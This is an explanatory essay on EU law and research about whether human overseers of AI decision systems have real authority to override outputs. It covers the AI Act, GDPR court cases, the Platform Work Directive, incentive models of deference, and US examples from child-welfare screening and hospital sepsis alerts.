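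The court based its ruling on what the employees had contributed, not on what they were entitled to do. It also held the poor evidence against Uber, which knew how its own team worked. In a separate Uber judgment that day, about drivers' access to information, the court found that some of the systems that match drivers to rides and set fares make automated decisions. Whether human involvement was only symbolic mattered most in the account closures.

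Two courts considered different questions about the same Austrian system, an algorithm that the public employment service (AMS) developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sorts them into groups with high, medium and low chances, and the group affects what support a person gets. Advisers could depart from the result. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 because it saw no sufficient legal basis for it.

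The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that the system did not make solely automated decisions because the employment service's rules left the final decision to the adviser. Three years later, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It held that the calculation is itself an automated decision if the result is decisive in assigning the jobseeker to a group. The adviser's right to make the final decision was not enough to rule this out, and the lower court had to make further findings about how much the result would influence advisers.

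The higher court looked at practice, whereas the first court had looked at formal power. But the AMS had only tested the algorithm before the ban, so a court has to predict how advisers would use it from their instructions, their training and the time they have for each jobseeker. Market surveillance authorities will face the same difficulty with deployers that start using a high-risk system after December 2027, because there will be no record yet of overseers departing from its outputs.

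Regulators can also impose large fines for breaches of Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group brought for more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. The Dutch authority examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's systems could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

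It is less clear whether the fine covers weak human review. Xinhua reports that Uber failed to provide "adequate human review", which suggests that there was some, but also quotes the authority's deputy chair saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber disagrees with the decision and will appeal. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026), a spokesperson says that the company's policies include human reviews. If the appeal is decided on the quality of those reviews, it could produce a more detailed test than the 2023 ruling did.

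None of these cases decided whether a reviewer's involvement is still meaningful if she disagrees with an output but follows it out of fear. It probably isn't, because someone who accepts a ranking to protect her bonus has no more influence on the result than someone who never reads the CV. A supermarket that penalises recruiters for departing from the ranking therefore takes a legal risk under the GDPR. A rejected applicant could argue that the software made the decision and the recruiter only signed it.

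This does little for the recruiter herself, because Article 22 protects the applicant, who will rarely know how the supermarket treats its staff. Levitina points out that an organisation may consider its human involvement meaningful and conclude that it need not tell people about automated decision-making at all, which makes a sham review very hard to detect. Even if the applicant wins, the GDPR gives the recruiter no claim to the bonus she lost.

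### The overseers whom EU law does protect

The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) directly protects reviewers at companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise people's work through an app or website. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) cites an estimate of 28.3 million platform workers in the EU in 2022. The often-quoted figure of 43 million is a forecast for 2025.

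Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to oversee the effects of their automated systems on workers, and to evaluate those effects at least every two years with the involvement of workers' representatives. Platforms must have enough staff to do this, with the "necessary competence, training and authority", "including for overriding automated decisions". These staff have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision.

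The Directive uses the same phrase as Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but explicitly includes the power to override in the reviewer's authority. The AI Act provides for that power in Article 14(4)(d), but has no equivalent protection.

The protection covers overseers "for exercising their functions", so it doesn't seem to extend to every departure from an AI output. A platform could presumably still discipline an employee who reopened a friend's account despite clear evidence of fraud. The case is harder when an overseer acted in good faith but was wrong. The wording suggests that she is protected, since someone who reviews decisions and occasionally makes mistakes is still doing her job.

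Proving the reason for a dismissal could be a bigger problem for overseers. Under Article 23, if a courier presents facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using her rights under the Directive, the platform must prove that it had another reason. That rule covers people performing platform work, but overseers may be ordinary office staff, and Article 10 has no such rule for them. Unless national law helps her, an overseer who loses her job after repeated overrides may have to prove that they were the reason.

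Errors by these systems can cost people their income. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey comes from outside the EU and relies on the workers' own accounts, but if a system's error rate were close to that, a protected overseer would have many decisions to override.

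### How far the Directive has become national law

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law (transpose it). Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Roughly ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the Directive. Writing the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three states that had transposed it, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

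Germany may take a while to transpose the directive. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that in late September the upper house of parliament asked the government for a bill, and that the government did not envisage extending the rules beyond platform work. The German supermarket recruiter will therefore probably not gain protection that way. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, a law firm's guide, says that Hungary had taken no steps to transpose the directive.

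The delay matters to overseers at private companies because, under settled case law of the Court of Justice, a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer. An overseer at a delivery company in Germany therefore cannot rely directly on Article 10 against the company in court. She can ask the court to interpret existing German law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and in some circumstances she could claim damages from the state for transposing it late. Neither option helps her much when she is deciding whether to override a suspension.

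The Commission has asked governments to transpose the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take them to court. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing the directive that protects whistleblowers late. Unions fear that some governments will use transposition to weaken existing labour law, Stawiska reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Even a state that copies Article 10 word for word can leave overseers without an affordable way to enforce it.

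### Data protection officers

The GDPR, which predates the AI Act, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on data protection law and monitors whether they follow it. The job can involve telling the organisation things it doesn't want to hear. Article 38(3) forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

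In *Leistritz* (C-534/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that this protection covers any decision that ends a data protection officer's role, puts her at a disadvantage or penalises her, if the employer makes it because of her tasks. She can still lose the post if she is no longer qualified or does not do the work. The Court said the aim is to preserve her functional independence. It said that officers' general job security is a matter of social policy, on which member states may set stricter rules if these do not undermine the GDPR.

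Article 38(3) of the GDPR shows that EU lawmakers can protect a professional judgement without making its holder impossible to remove, but it is only partly suitable as a model for overseers. A data protection officer gives advice that management can reject, whereas a recruiter who rejects a ranking makes the decision on the supermarket's behalf. If no manager could give her instructions about that decision, the supermarket would be responsible for hiring choices it could not control, possibly made by hundreds of recruiters in a large chain. The ban on penalties is easier to apply to overseers than the ban on instructions. A supermarket can tell its recruiters which qualifications matter for a job without punishing them for finding that the tool has assessed a candidate wrongly.

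Levitina suggests that data protection officers check that organisations set proper standards for human reviewers and examine how they work. An officer who found that recruiters are marked down on the appraisal form for departing from AI outputs could raise this with the board, with protection that the recruiters do not have. She could not change the form, though, and Levitina notes that the benefit depends on the officer's competence.

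### Reporting a breach is different from departing from an output

Article 87 of the AI Act brings in the whistleblower protection of Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the Whistleblower Directive. The directive bans any form of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, a withheld promotion and a negative performance assessment. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. She is protected even if she was wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true and used a permitted channel.

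A recruiter does not get whistleblower protection just for departing from a tool's ranking. The protection is for people who tell their employer, an authority or in some cases the public that someone is breaking the rules, and she has only decided that an applicant deserves an interview. The tool can be wrong about that applicant without anyone having broken the law, since the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and no system is right every time. A recruiter might also depart from rankings several times in a morning, so filing a whistleblower report each time would be impractical.

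On Monday, the recruiter invites the applicant ranked 190th, and her manager marks her down for it. On Thursday, she reports to the authority that the supermarket penalises recruiters for departing from rankings. If the supermarket then moves her to the night shift because of the report, that is retaliation against a whistleblower. The Whistleblower Directive does not undo Monday's bad mark, because she received it before she made the report.

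Thursday's report may qualify even on the formal reading of Article 26(2). The Whistleblower Directive defines breaches to include both unlawful acts and acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of EU rules. Giving recruiters a right to depart from AI outputs and then punishing them for using it arguably defeats the purpose of Article 26(2). An overseer therefore does not need to be sure which reading a court would adopt before she reports. But her employer cannot breach Article 26(2) until the deployer's duties start to apply in December 2027.

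### What to infer from the AI Act's silence

The AI Act has no such protection for the overseers of high-risk systems. The formal reading relies on the inference that lawmakers left it out on purpose. But they may have seen no need for it because they thought "authority" already included it.

The drafting of the Platform Work Directive strongly supports the first inference. The Commission's December 2021 proposal already required overseers to have the "necessary competence, training and authority". A separate sentence protected them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for overriding automated decisions. A year later the Council put the same three attributes into what became Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but left out the protection. The two laws were negotiated at the same time, and Recital 9 of the AI Act refers to the Directive, so lawmakers had a model for that protection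 available.

The Directive also undermines the idea that "authority" includes protection. If it did, Article 10 would not need a separate sentence on protection. Article 11 supports the same reading. It entitles workers to discuss a decision with a contact person at the platform, and that person too must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the article does not protect them from dismissal.

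But the AI Act may be silent on job protection for overseers simply because it is not an employment law. It rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for the internal market but excludes provisions on the rights and interests of employed persons. That exclusion isn't absolute in practice, since the Whistleblower Directive also relies partly on Article 114 and bars employers from dismissing whistleblowers. The Platform Work Directive rests largely on the treaty's social policy chapter, and different ministers and parliamentary committees handled it. Those responsible for the AI Act may have left job protection to labour law without considering whether overseers should have it, so the Act's silence is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice.

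Both inferences tend to merge two questions. The first is whether the overseer has a right of her own against her employer. The comparison with the Directive comes close to settling that the AI Act gives her none. Article 26(2) has no provision for challenging a dismissal or recovering a lost bonus, so a court would have to invent both the right and its conditions. She would need to base her claim on national law. German law, for example, forbids employers to disadvantage employees for exercising their rights in a permissible way, but a court would first have to decide whether a recruiter who rejects a ranking is exercising a right or simply doing her job.

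The AI Act's silence is much weaker evidence on the other question, whether the *deployer* breaches its duty when it penalises departures. A market surveillance authority could find that a €200 deduction for every departure breaches Article 26(2), and could order the supermarket to end it, without giving the recruiter any new employment right. Under the GDPR cases, an organisation is already responsible if the human involvement is not real, but the reviewer herself has no claim. The AI Act's silence is therefore compatible with the limited version of the substantive reading.

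### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission may soon propose protection for a much larger group of workers. It is preparing a Quality Jobs Act, which is to include a chapter on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. According to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026), the responsible Commission vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The European Federation of Building and Woodworkers (EFBWW) reported that it was still unpublished on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters to influence it. It does not appear to have been published in the days since.

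There is therefore no official wording on human oversight to compare with Article 26(2). The European Commission's policy page *Future of Work in Europe* states that algorithmic management must be transparent and "subject to human oversight", which the AI Act already requires of high-risk systems. Aloisi and De Stefano want enforceable rights to *independent* human review and a duty on employers to suspend harmful systems. They argue that existing law leaves gaps because the Platform Work Directive applies only to platforms, the AI Act does not cover management software that does not count as AI, and a system can satisfy the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets. The last gap can affect overseers too, since an employer could use lawful data about a recruiter's speed to set a target that leaves her no time to question a ranking.

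If the new law copies Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, it will protect people who oversee systems that manage staff, such as a shift planner at the supermarket. It would help the recruiter only if it also covers job applicants. It would probably not help a bank employee who reviews credit scores or an official who reviews benefit decisions, because the systems they oversee make decisions about customers and claimants.

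## Why might a person with the right to override still follow the system?

A recruiter may follow an AI system's ranking even when nobody disputes her right to reject it. She may be afraid to reject it, or she may lack the time or knowledge to do so.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists operators' authority to decide among the common assumptions about human oversight that often turn out to be wrong. It writes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with complex or specialised data. It also writes that operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear "implicit or explicit consequences" from their organisation for overriding. The EDPS states that it is not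 offering a legal interpretation, so this is not its view of what Article 26(2) requires.

The EDPS's example is a poor fit because the outside experts in it had no right to override the system. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise English school-leavers' grades based on their schools' past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS, and disadvantaged students suffered most. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged with it only to a limited extent. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

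The advisers' case is easy because they could not change the grades, even if they were not afraid to. An overseer in that position would lack authority on either reading of Article 26(2). The recruiter's case is harder because she has the power to override the system but does not use it.

### Formal and real authority

Economists commonly describe this gap as one between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions (Aghion and Tirole, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, 1997). Shareholders formally control a company's board, for example, but the board may do what the top executives want, and the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

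In their model, a boss holds the right to decide and a subordinate looks for projects. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and ends up knowing either everything or nothing. If the boss knows the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she knows nothing, she approves his proposal, because his favourite project is on average worth something to her, while one picked blindly could be a disaster. He then has real authority, even though she could overrule him at any time.

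If the boss is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate's proposal decides the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose she has time to look into one project in ten, and he is informed about nine in ten. Her judgement then decides 10% of cases and his decides 81%. In the other 9%, neither is informed and nothing happens. The more decisions she is responsible for, the less she learns about each, and the more control passes to him.

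*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system which selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The recruiter with 300 rankings a day and thirty seconds for each is much like the overloaded boss. She rarely knows enough to improve on the system's rankings, so she sensibly approves nearly all of them.

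But the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model has nobody above her. Once she is informed, she gets her way and faces no penalty for reversing her subordinate. Aghion and Tirole also consider giving an employee the right to decide, but in that version the employer cannot overrule him afterwards. The recruiter has no guarantee that his decision will stand. Their theory explains why an overseer who knows too little follows the tool, but it doesn't explain why an overseer who knows enough would also follow it.

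### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine philosophy, law, psychology and computer science to work out when oversight reduces risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
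- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about a risk;
- self-control, meaning that she can choose any course open to her and carry it through, which someone who is exhausted may be unable to do;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks.

Causal power is the obvious counterpart of "authority". It rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or input that the workplace ignores by default. In a footnote, they distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as pressing a stop button for fun and halting a whole production line. A penalised override seems to be real but unattractive. If the recruiter loses €200 whenever she rejects a ranking, she still has causal power, because the applicant still gets the interview.

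In Sterz and colleagues' scheme, a penalty for departing from the system's output most likely belongs under fitting intentions. They discuss an overseer who must file a report after each override and lets some outputs stand because she doubts she could explain her decision well. They treat this as a case of accountability leading to unfitting intentions. They also read Article 26(2) as requiring epistemic access and causal power, but find little in the Act that corresponds to intentions, since it regulates what people do and not why. A deployer's lawyer could use this reading to argue that penalties for departing fall outside Article 26(2), though Sterz and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

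The label doesn't suit the recruiter very well. She wants the applicant to have a fair chance, but her employer penalises her for acting on that. EDPS builds on the same four conditions but describes one of them as agency, the ability to override when appropriate, which it ties to the absence of fear. By that definition, the penalty weakens her agency. EDPS doesn't apply this consistently, because when it discusses Australian welfare staff who processed debt notices without proper review under pressure from targets, it treats the problem as one of intentions.

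The classification should not matter much. A €200 deduction is the employer's act, so a law that regulates conduct can cover it regardless of its effect on the recruiter's state of mind. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. An employer is better placed to prevent this, since it often creates the conflict. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists organisational protection alongside authority, time, evidence and expertise, and proposes testing for all of them.

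On Sterz and colleagues' account, anyone who meets the first three of the four conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. So a recruiter who knowingly follows a bad ranking to protect her bonus is responsible for the rejection, though the supermarket can be responsible too. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The recruiter does have a choice, so she may well feel responsible for the rejection, even though preventing it would have put her bonus at risk.

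### When the recommendation itself makes departing costly

Departing from a recommendation can leave an overseer worse off even if no rule mentions departures. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as both information and a default. Its main example is a judge who must decide whether to jail a defendant or release him on bail. She can err by jailing someone who would have behaved or by releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should release him whenever she puts the risk below 50%.

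McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal loss for being wrong after departing from the recommendation. Suppose either mistake normally gives the judge a loss of 1, but she loses an extra 2 if she releases a defendant the algorithm recommended jailing and he reoffends. The risk of reoffending above which she jails him falls from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 25%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% would now jail a man she would otherwise have released. Her 40% estimate already accounts for the information in the recommendation, so only the extra loss changes her decision.

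As the extra loss grows, the judge departs from the recommendation only when she is practically certain it is wrong. Her own knowledge, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, has less and less effect on her decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings this makes giving any recommendation worse than giving none.

Some of the extra loss from a mistaken override comes from institutions. A hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the algorithm rated that person highly. The risk is also lopsided, because when an employer rejects a good applicant, nobody sees how well she would have done. But part of the loss may be psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they measure both from a reference point. If the recommendation sets that point, and losses weigh twice as much as gains, a mistake made against the recommendation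 feels twice as bad as the same mistake made with it. This would happen even with a supportive employer, so a deployer is not to blame for all of an overseer's reluctance.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed burden on any departure, right or wrong. The decision-maker may then follow a recommendation even when she knows for certain that it is mistaken. They think this may be less realistic for judges and doctors, but say it captures cases where a designer imposes the burden regardless of the outcome. A workplace where every override needs a form and a manager's signature seems to be such a case.

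### A simple rule for the overseer's choice

One small formula can combine these ideas. The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any of the papers.

The tool recommends rejecting an applicant, and the recruiter can either follow it or invite the applicant to an interview. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, as she sees it after reading the CV and considering the tool's score. Three personal costs matter to her:

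- F is what she loses by having followed a wrong output;
- D is what she loses by a mistaken departure, when the output was right after all;
- c is the fixed cost of any departure, right or wrong.

Following costs her pF on average, and departing costs her (1 − p)D + c. She departs only if departing is cheaper, which means only if

p > (D + c) / (F + D)

If both mistakes are equally bad for her and departing has no downside of its own (F = D = 1 and c = 0), the threshold is 0.5, and she goes with whatever she thinks is more likely to be right. If a mistaken departure is four times as bad for her as a mistaken acceptance, and every departure has some downside of its own (F = 1, D = 4 and c = 0.5), the threshold rises to 4.5/5, or 0.9. She will then reject an applicant if the system recommends it, even when she is 80% sure the applicant deserves an interview.

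When the tool is wrong, the overseer loses F by following it and c by correcting it. If c is at least as large as F, she never departs from its output, even when she is certain that it is wrong and has both the right to override it and a working button to do so.

F also depends on how likely a wrongful rejection is to be discovered. Suppose the supermarket penalises both kinds of mistake equally and doesn't penalise departures in themselves, but discovers only one in ten wrongful rejections and every pointless interview. Then F is 0.1 and D is 1, and the threshold is about 0.91. Even a fair employer can end up with a recruiter as timid as the one above, because it seldom learns that a rejection was wrong.

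The formula helps apply the limited version of the substantive reading of Article 26(2), under which a deployer may hold overseers to account but may not penalise departing as such. A €200 deduction for every departure is part of c and plainly penalises departing as such. D is harder to judge, because employers can legitimately criticise mistakes. A large gap between D and F that the employer has created should arouse suspicion, because the recruiter is then penalised more for the same quality of judgement when she has disagreed with the tool.

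### What the costs do to 1,000 decisions

Suppose the tool recommends 1,000 rejections. Most are sound, some are doubtful and a few are almost certainly wrong. The recruiter correctly judges how likely each one is to be wrong.

| Outputs | Chance that each is wrong | Expected errors if she follows | Expected errors if she departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2% | 18 | 882 |
| 60 | 60% | 36 | 24 |
| 40 | 95% | 38 | 2 |

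If she never departs from the system's output, the expected number of errors is 18 + 36 + 38 = 92. With a threshold of 0.5, she departs in the 60 doubtful cases and the 40 clear ones, and the expected number falls to 18 + 24 + 2 = 44. With a threshold of 0.9, she departs only in the 40 clear cases, and the expected number is 18 + 36 + 2 = 56.

The personal disadvantages of overriding therefore lead to 12 more errors, all of them in doubtful cases. The recruiter still catches the blunders, so the supermarket could truthfully point to bad rankings that she has overturned. Her success rate also rises. At the lower threshold she overrides the system 100 times and is right 74 times. At the higher one she overrides it 40 times and is right 38 times, or 95% of the time. A manager who looked only at how often her overrides were right would prefer the higher threshold, even though it lets more errors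 through.

The count of twelve errors in a thousand can understate the harm because it weights a wrongful rejection and a pointless interview equally. If a wrongful rejection does four times as much harm as a pointless interview, the total harm is 98 units at a threshold of 0.5 and 218 at 0.9.

If the supermarket removed only the fixed burden of overriding, the threshold would still be 0.8. If it kept that burden but treated both kinds of mistake alike, the threshold would be 0.75. In either case, the recruiter would still follow the tool in the 60 doubtful cases. A deployer could therefore abolish an irritating form, see no change in its override rate and wrongly conclude that the form had never mattered.

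The provider can also help. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which frees the decision-maker from the burden of contradicting it. In the example, the tool would leave the doubtful applicants unranked. This only works if the tool can identify the doubtful cases, and many of its wrong predictions may be ones it rates with high confidence.

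### The cost of finding out

So far we have assumed that the recruiter knows p without effort. In reality she has to read the CV to learn it, which takes time whether or not she then agrees with the tool.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) show in *When Thinking Pays Off* that the effort of working out an answer can by itself make people rely on AI too much. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. She gains γ for a correct answer and loses β for a wrong one. Working out her own answer takes effort λ. She accepts the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least her own chance minus λ/(γ + β). If that fraction is 0.1, someone who would be right 85% of the time defers to an AI that is right 78% of the time. She does so without being biased or misinformed, because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort to her.

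One experiment tested whether bonuses could reduce overreliance on AI. It gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group received £0.06 for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second received £0.03, plus a £0.03 bonus for each correct answer they had worked out themselves. The third also received £0.03, but its bonus was £0.06 and applied only where the AI was not confident. The third group's bonus reduced overreliance and improved results, while the second group's led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. The task was very different from hiring, but the experiment shows that people's reliance on AI responds to financial incentives.

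A recruiter who loses something by departing from the tool's outputs also has less reason to check them. Suppose one output in ten is wrong and reading the CV would tell her for certain whether it is. If F is 1 and she loses nothing by departing, reading reduces her loss by 0.1 on average, because she avoids a loss of 1 one time in ten. If she loses 0.5 each time she departs, reading reduces her average loss by only 0.05. If she loses 1 or more, reading doesn't reduce it at all, since she would follow the tool whatever she found. She will then probably stop reading CVs, and to an observer she will look exactly like someone with automation bias.

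### What the rule leaves out

The recruiter in the formula cares only about herself, but most people don't behave like that. A sense of professional duty or concern for the applicant can outweigh a good deal of pressure, and either has the same effect as a higher F. If her conscience makes following a wrong output feel four times as bad, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 4.5/8, or about 0.56, and she invites the 60 doubtful applicants after all. The supermarket then gets good decisions, but she bears the personal consequences of overriding the system.

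Fear of personal consequences can also lead people to override the system. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers who expect a penalty for relying on AI, perhaps because it makes them look less able. In the model, they ignore useful recommendations when the expected penalty is larger than the gain in accuracy. A recruiter whose colleagues look down on anyone who "just does what the computer says" may override too often, so a high override rate doesn't prove that people feel free to use their own judgment.

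The most serious omission is that overseers can misjudge p. If the recruiter trusts the tool so much that the 40 clear errors look fine to her, making it easier to depart from its outputs will achieve nothing. Overconfidence in her own judgment is worse, because it can add errors. Suppose she wrongly believes that 100 of the 900 sound rejections are each 60% likely to be mistaken. With a threshold of 0.5, she departs from all 100, and the expected errors rise from 44 to 140, well above the 92 expected from the tool alone. With a threshold of 0.9, she accepts those rejections, and the total stays at 56.

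McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that if a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake differently from her organisation, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve her decisions from the organisation's point of view. An employer that makes it difficult to depart from recommendations is therefore not necessarily acting in bad faith, because it may have good reason to doubt its staff's judgement. But this is a crude response to that doubt, since it also deters recruiters whose judgement is sound from departing.

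## How do managers, approval rules and performance targets restrict departures?

An employer can reduce departures from AI outputs without abolishing the right to depart. It can require staff to ask a manager first, set a target that they will miss if they depart often, or tell them what to do. The workplaces described here are all American, so the AI Act does not apply to them. They show how such rules affect people who formally keep the right to depart, but not what Article 26(2) allows.

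### Approval and monitoring in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The algorithm turns county records, such as earlier reports and jail bookings, into a score from 1 to 20. A call screener takes the report, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides, and the investigators never see the score.

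In the tool's first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child would end up in care made the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could still close the report without an investigation if a supervisor approved, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The supervisor had to justify the override in writing, and the county reviewed these overrides, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

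In November 2018 the county renamed this rule the high-risk protocol and added a low-risk protocol, under which the default is not to investigate. The low-risk default originally covered scores under 11 where every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 where every child was at least 7 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors can override both defaults, and the department writes that they do so regularly.

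The supervisors had clear formal authority, and they used it. In 2019 the department asked itself whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score", and answered that supervisors had full discretion. Between December 2016 and November 2018, supervisors sent only 61% of the "mandatory" reports for investigation.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which an internal analytics team discussed how often workers overrode the mandatory scores. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable number of overrides, but some felt they had exceeded an unspoken limit in certain months. One supervisor said that when a report has a high score but a minor allegation, and the screener asks whether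 she has to assign it, they talk it through because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some workers said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement.

Supervisors who followed the score could also face complaints from investigators about weak cases. They could not easily explain why they had sent such a case on, since the investigators had not seen the score. One supervisor closed a report with a score of 13, to which no default applied, partly to spare the investigators.

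Supervisors also had little time to override a score. During the observations, two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six and a half minutes each. An override that takes an extra five minutes nearly doubles the time spent on a case. Kawakami and colleagues found that workers may go along with a high score partly to avoid this extra work.

The study covers only 13 people in one office, relies on their own accounts of their motives, and doesn't count how often they gave in to pressure. The workers described pressure but did not describe punishment. But the 61% figure does not contradict their account, because a supervisor can override four high scores in ten and still hold back from overriding another.

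In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that its defaults had produced only minimal additional agreement with the tool, and that it was considering a "stronger approach" for very high and very low scores. Staff who sensed that management wanted them to agree with the tool more often were therefore right, even if nobody had set a limit on departures. The county's 2024 summary mentions this pressure under a heading about how screeners *think* the tool is being used, as if it were mainly a matter of perception.

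If the AI Act applied, Allegheny would be a difficult case under the limited version of the substantive reading. No known rule penalised supervisors for overriding a score, and a public agency has good reason to monitor how often its staff override scores. The county could have removed much of the uncertainty by telling supervisors that there was no limit on overrides. Its failure to do so looks more like a lack of support than a lack of authority.

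A rule's influence is also hard to separate from that of the score itself. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Caseworkers might reasonably give extreme scores more weight because they are more informative, but in Allegheny those are also the scores that come with a default.

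### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Many American hospitals use software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs fast treatment. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, got an alert for a patient and was sure it was wrong, because the software had not taken his leukaemia into account. She said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection, and the test was negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises her account from a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report.

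The hospital, however, said that the protocol was recommended but not required, and that nurses faced no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who strongly disagreed with an alert should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician.

Becker's does not settle who was right. Beebe may have misunderstood the rule, or the ward may have applied it more strictly than the hospital's spokesperson described. The patient had the blood test either way. Giving nurses the right to depart from an alert achieves little if an experienced nurse believes she doesn't have it.

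A survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United suggests that other nurses have had similar experiences. In the survey, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. Besides the small size of this group, the findings are limited by their reliance on nurses' own accounts of when the AI was wrong and what the rules were. The union also campaigns on the issue.

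In a later survey by National Nurses United, half of the respondents said their employer used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said the result did not match their own assessment. If such a system underestimates the hours, nurses have less time to question its outputs. Where hospitals used images and sounds to score pain or wounds, 29% of nurses said they could not revise the AI's assessment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI*. Those nurses would lack authority even on the formal reading of Article 26(2).

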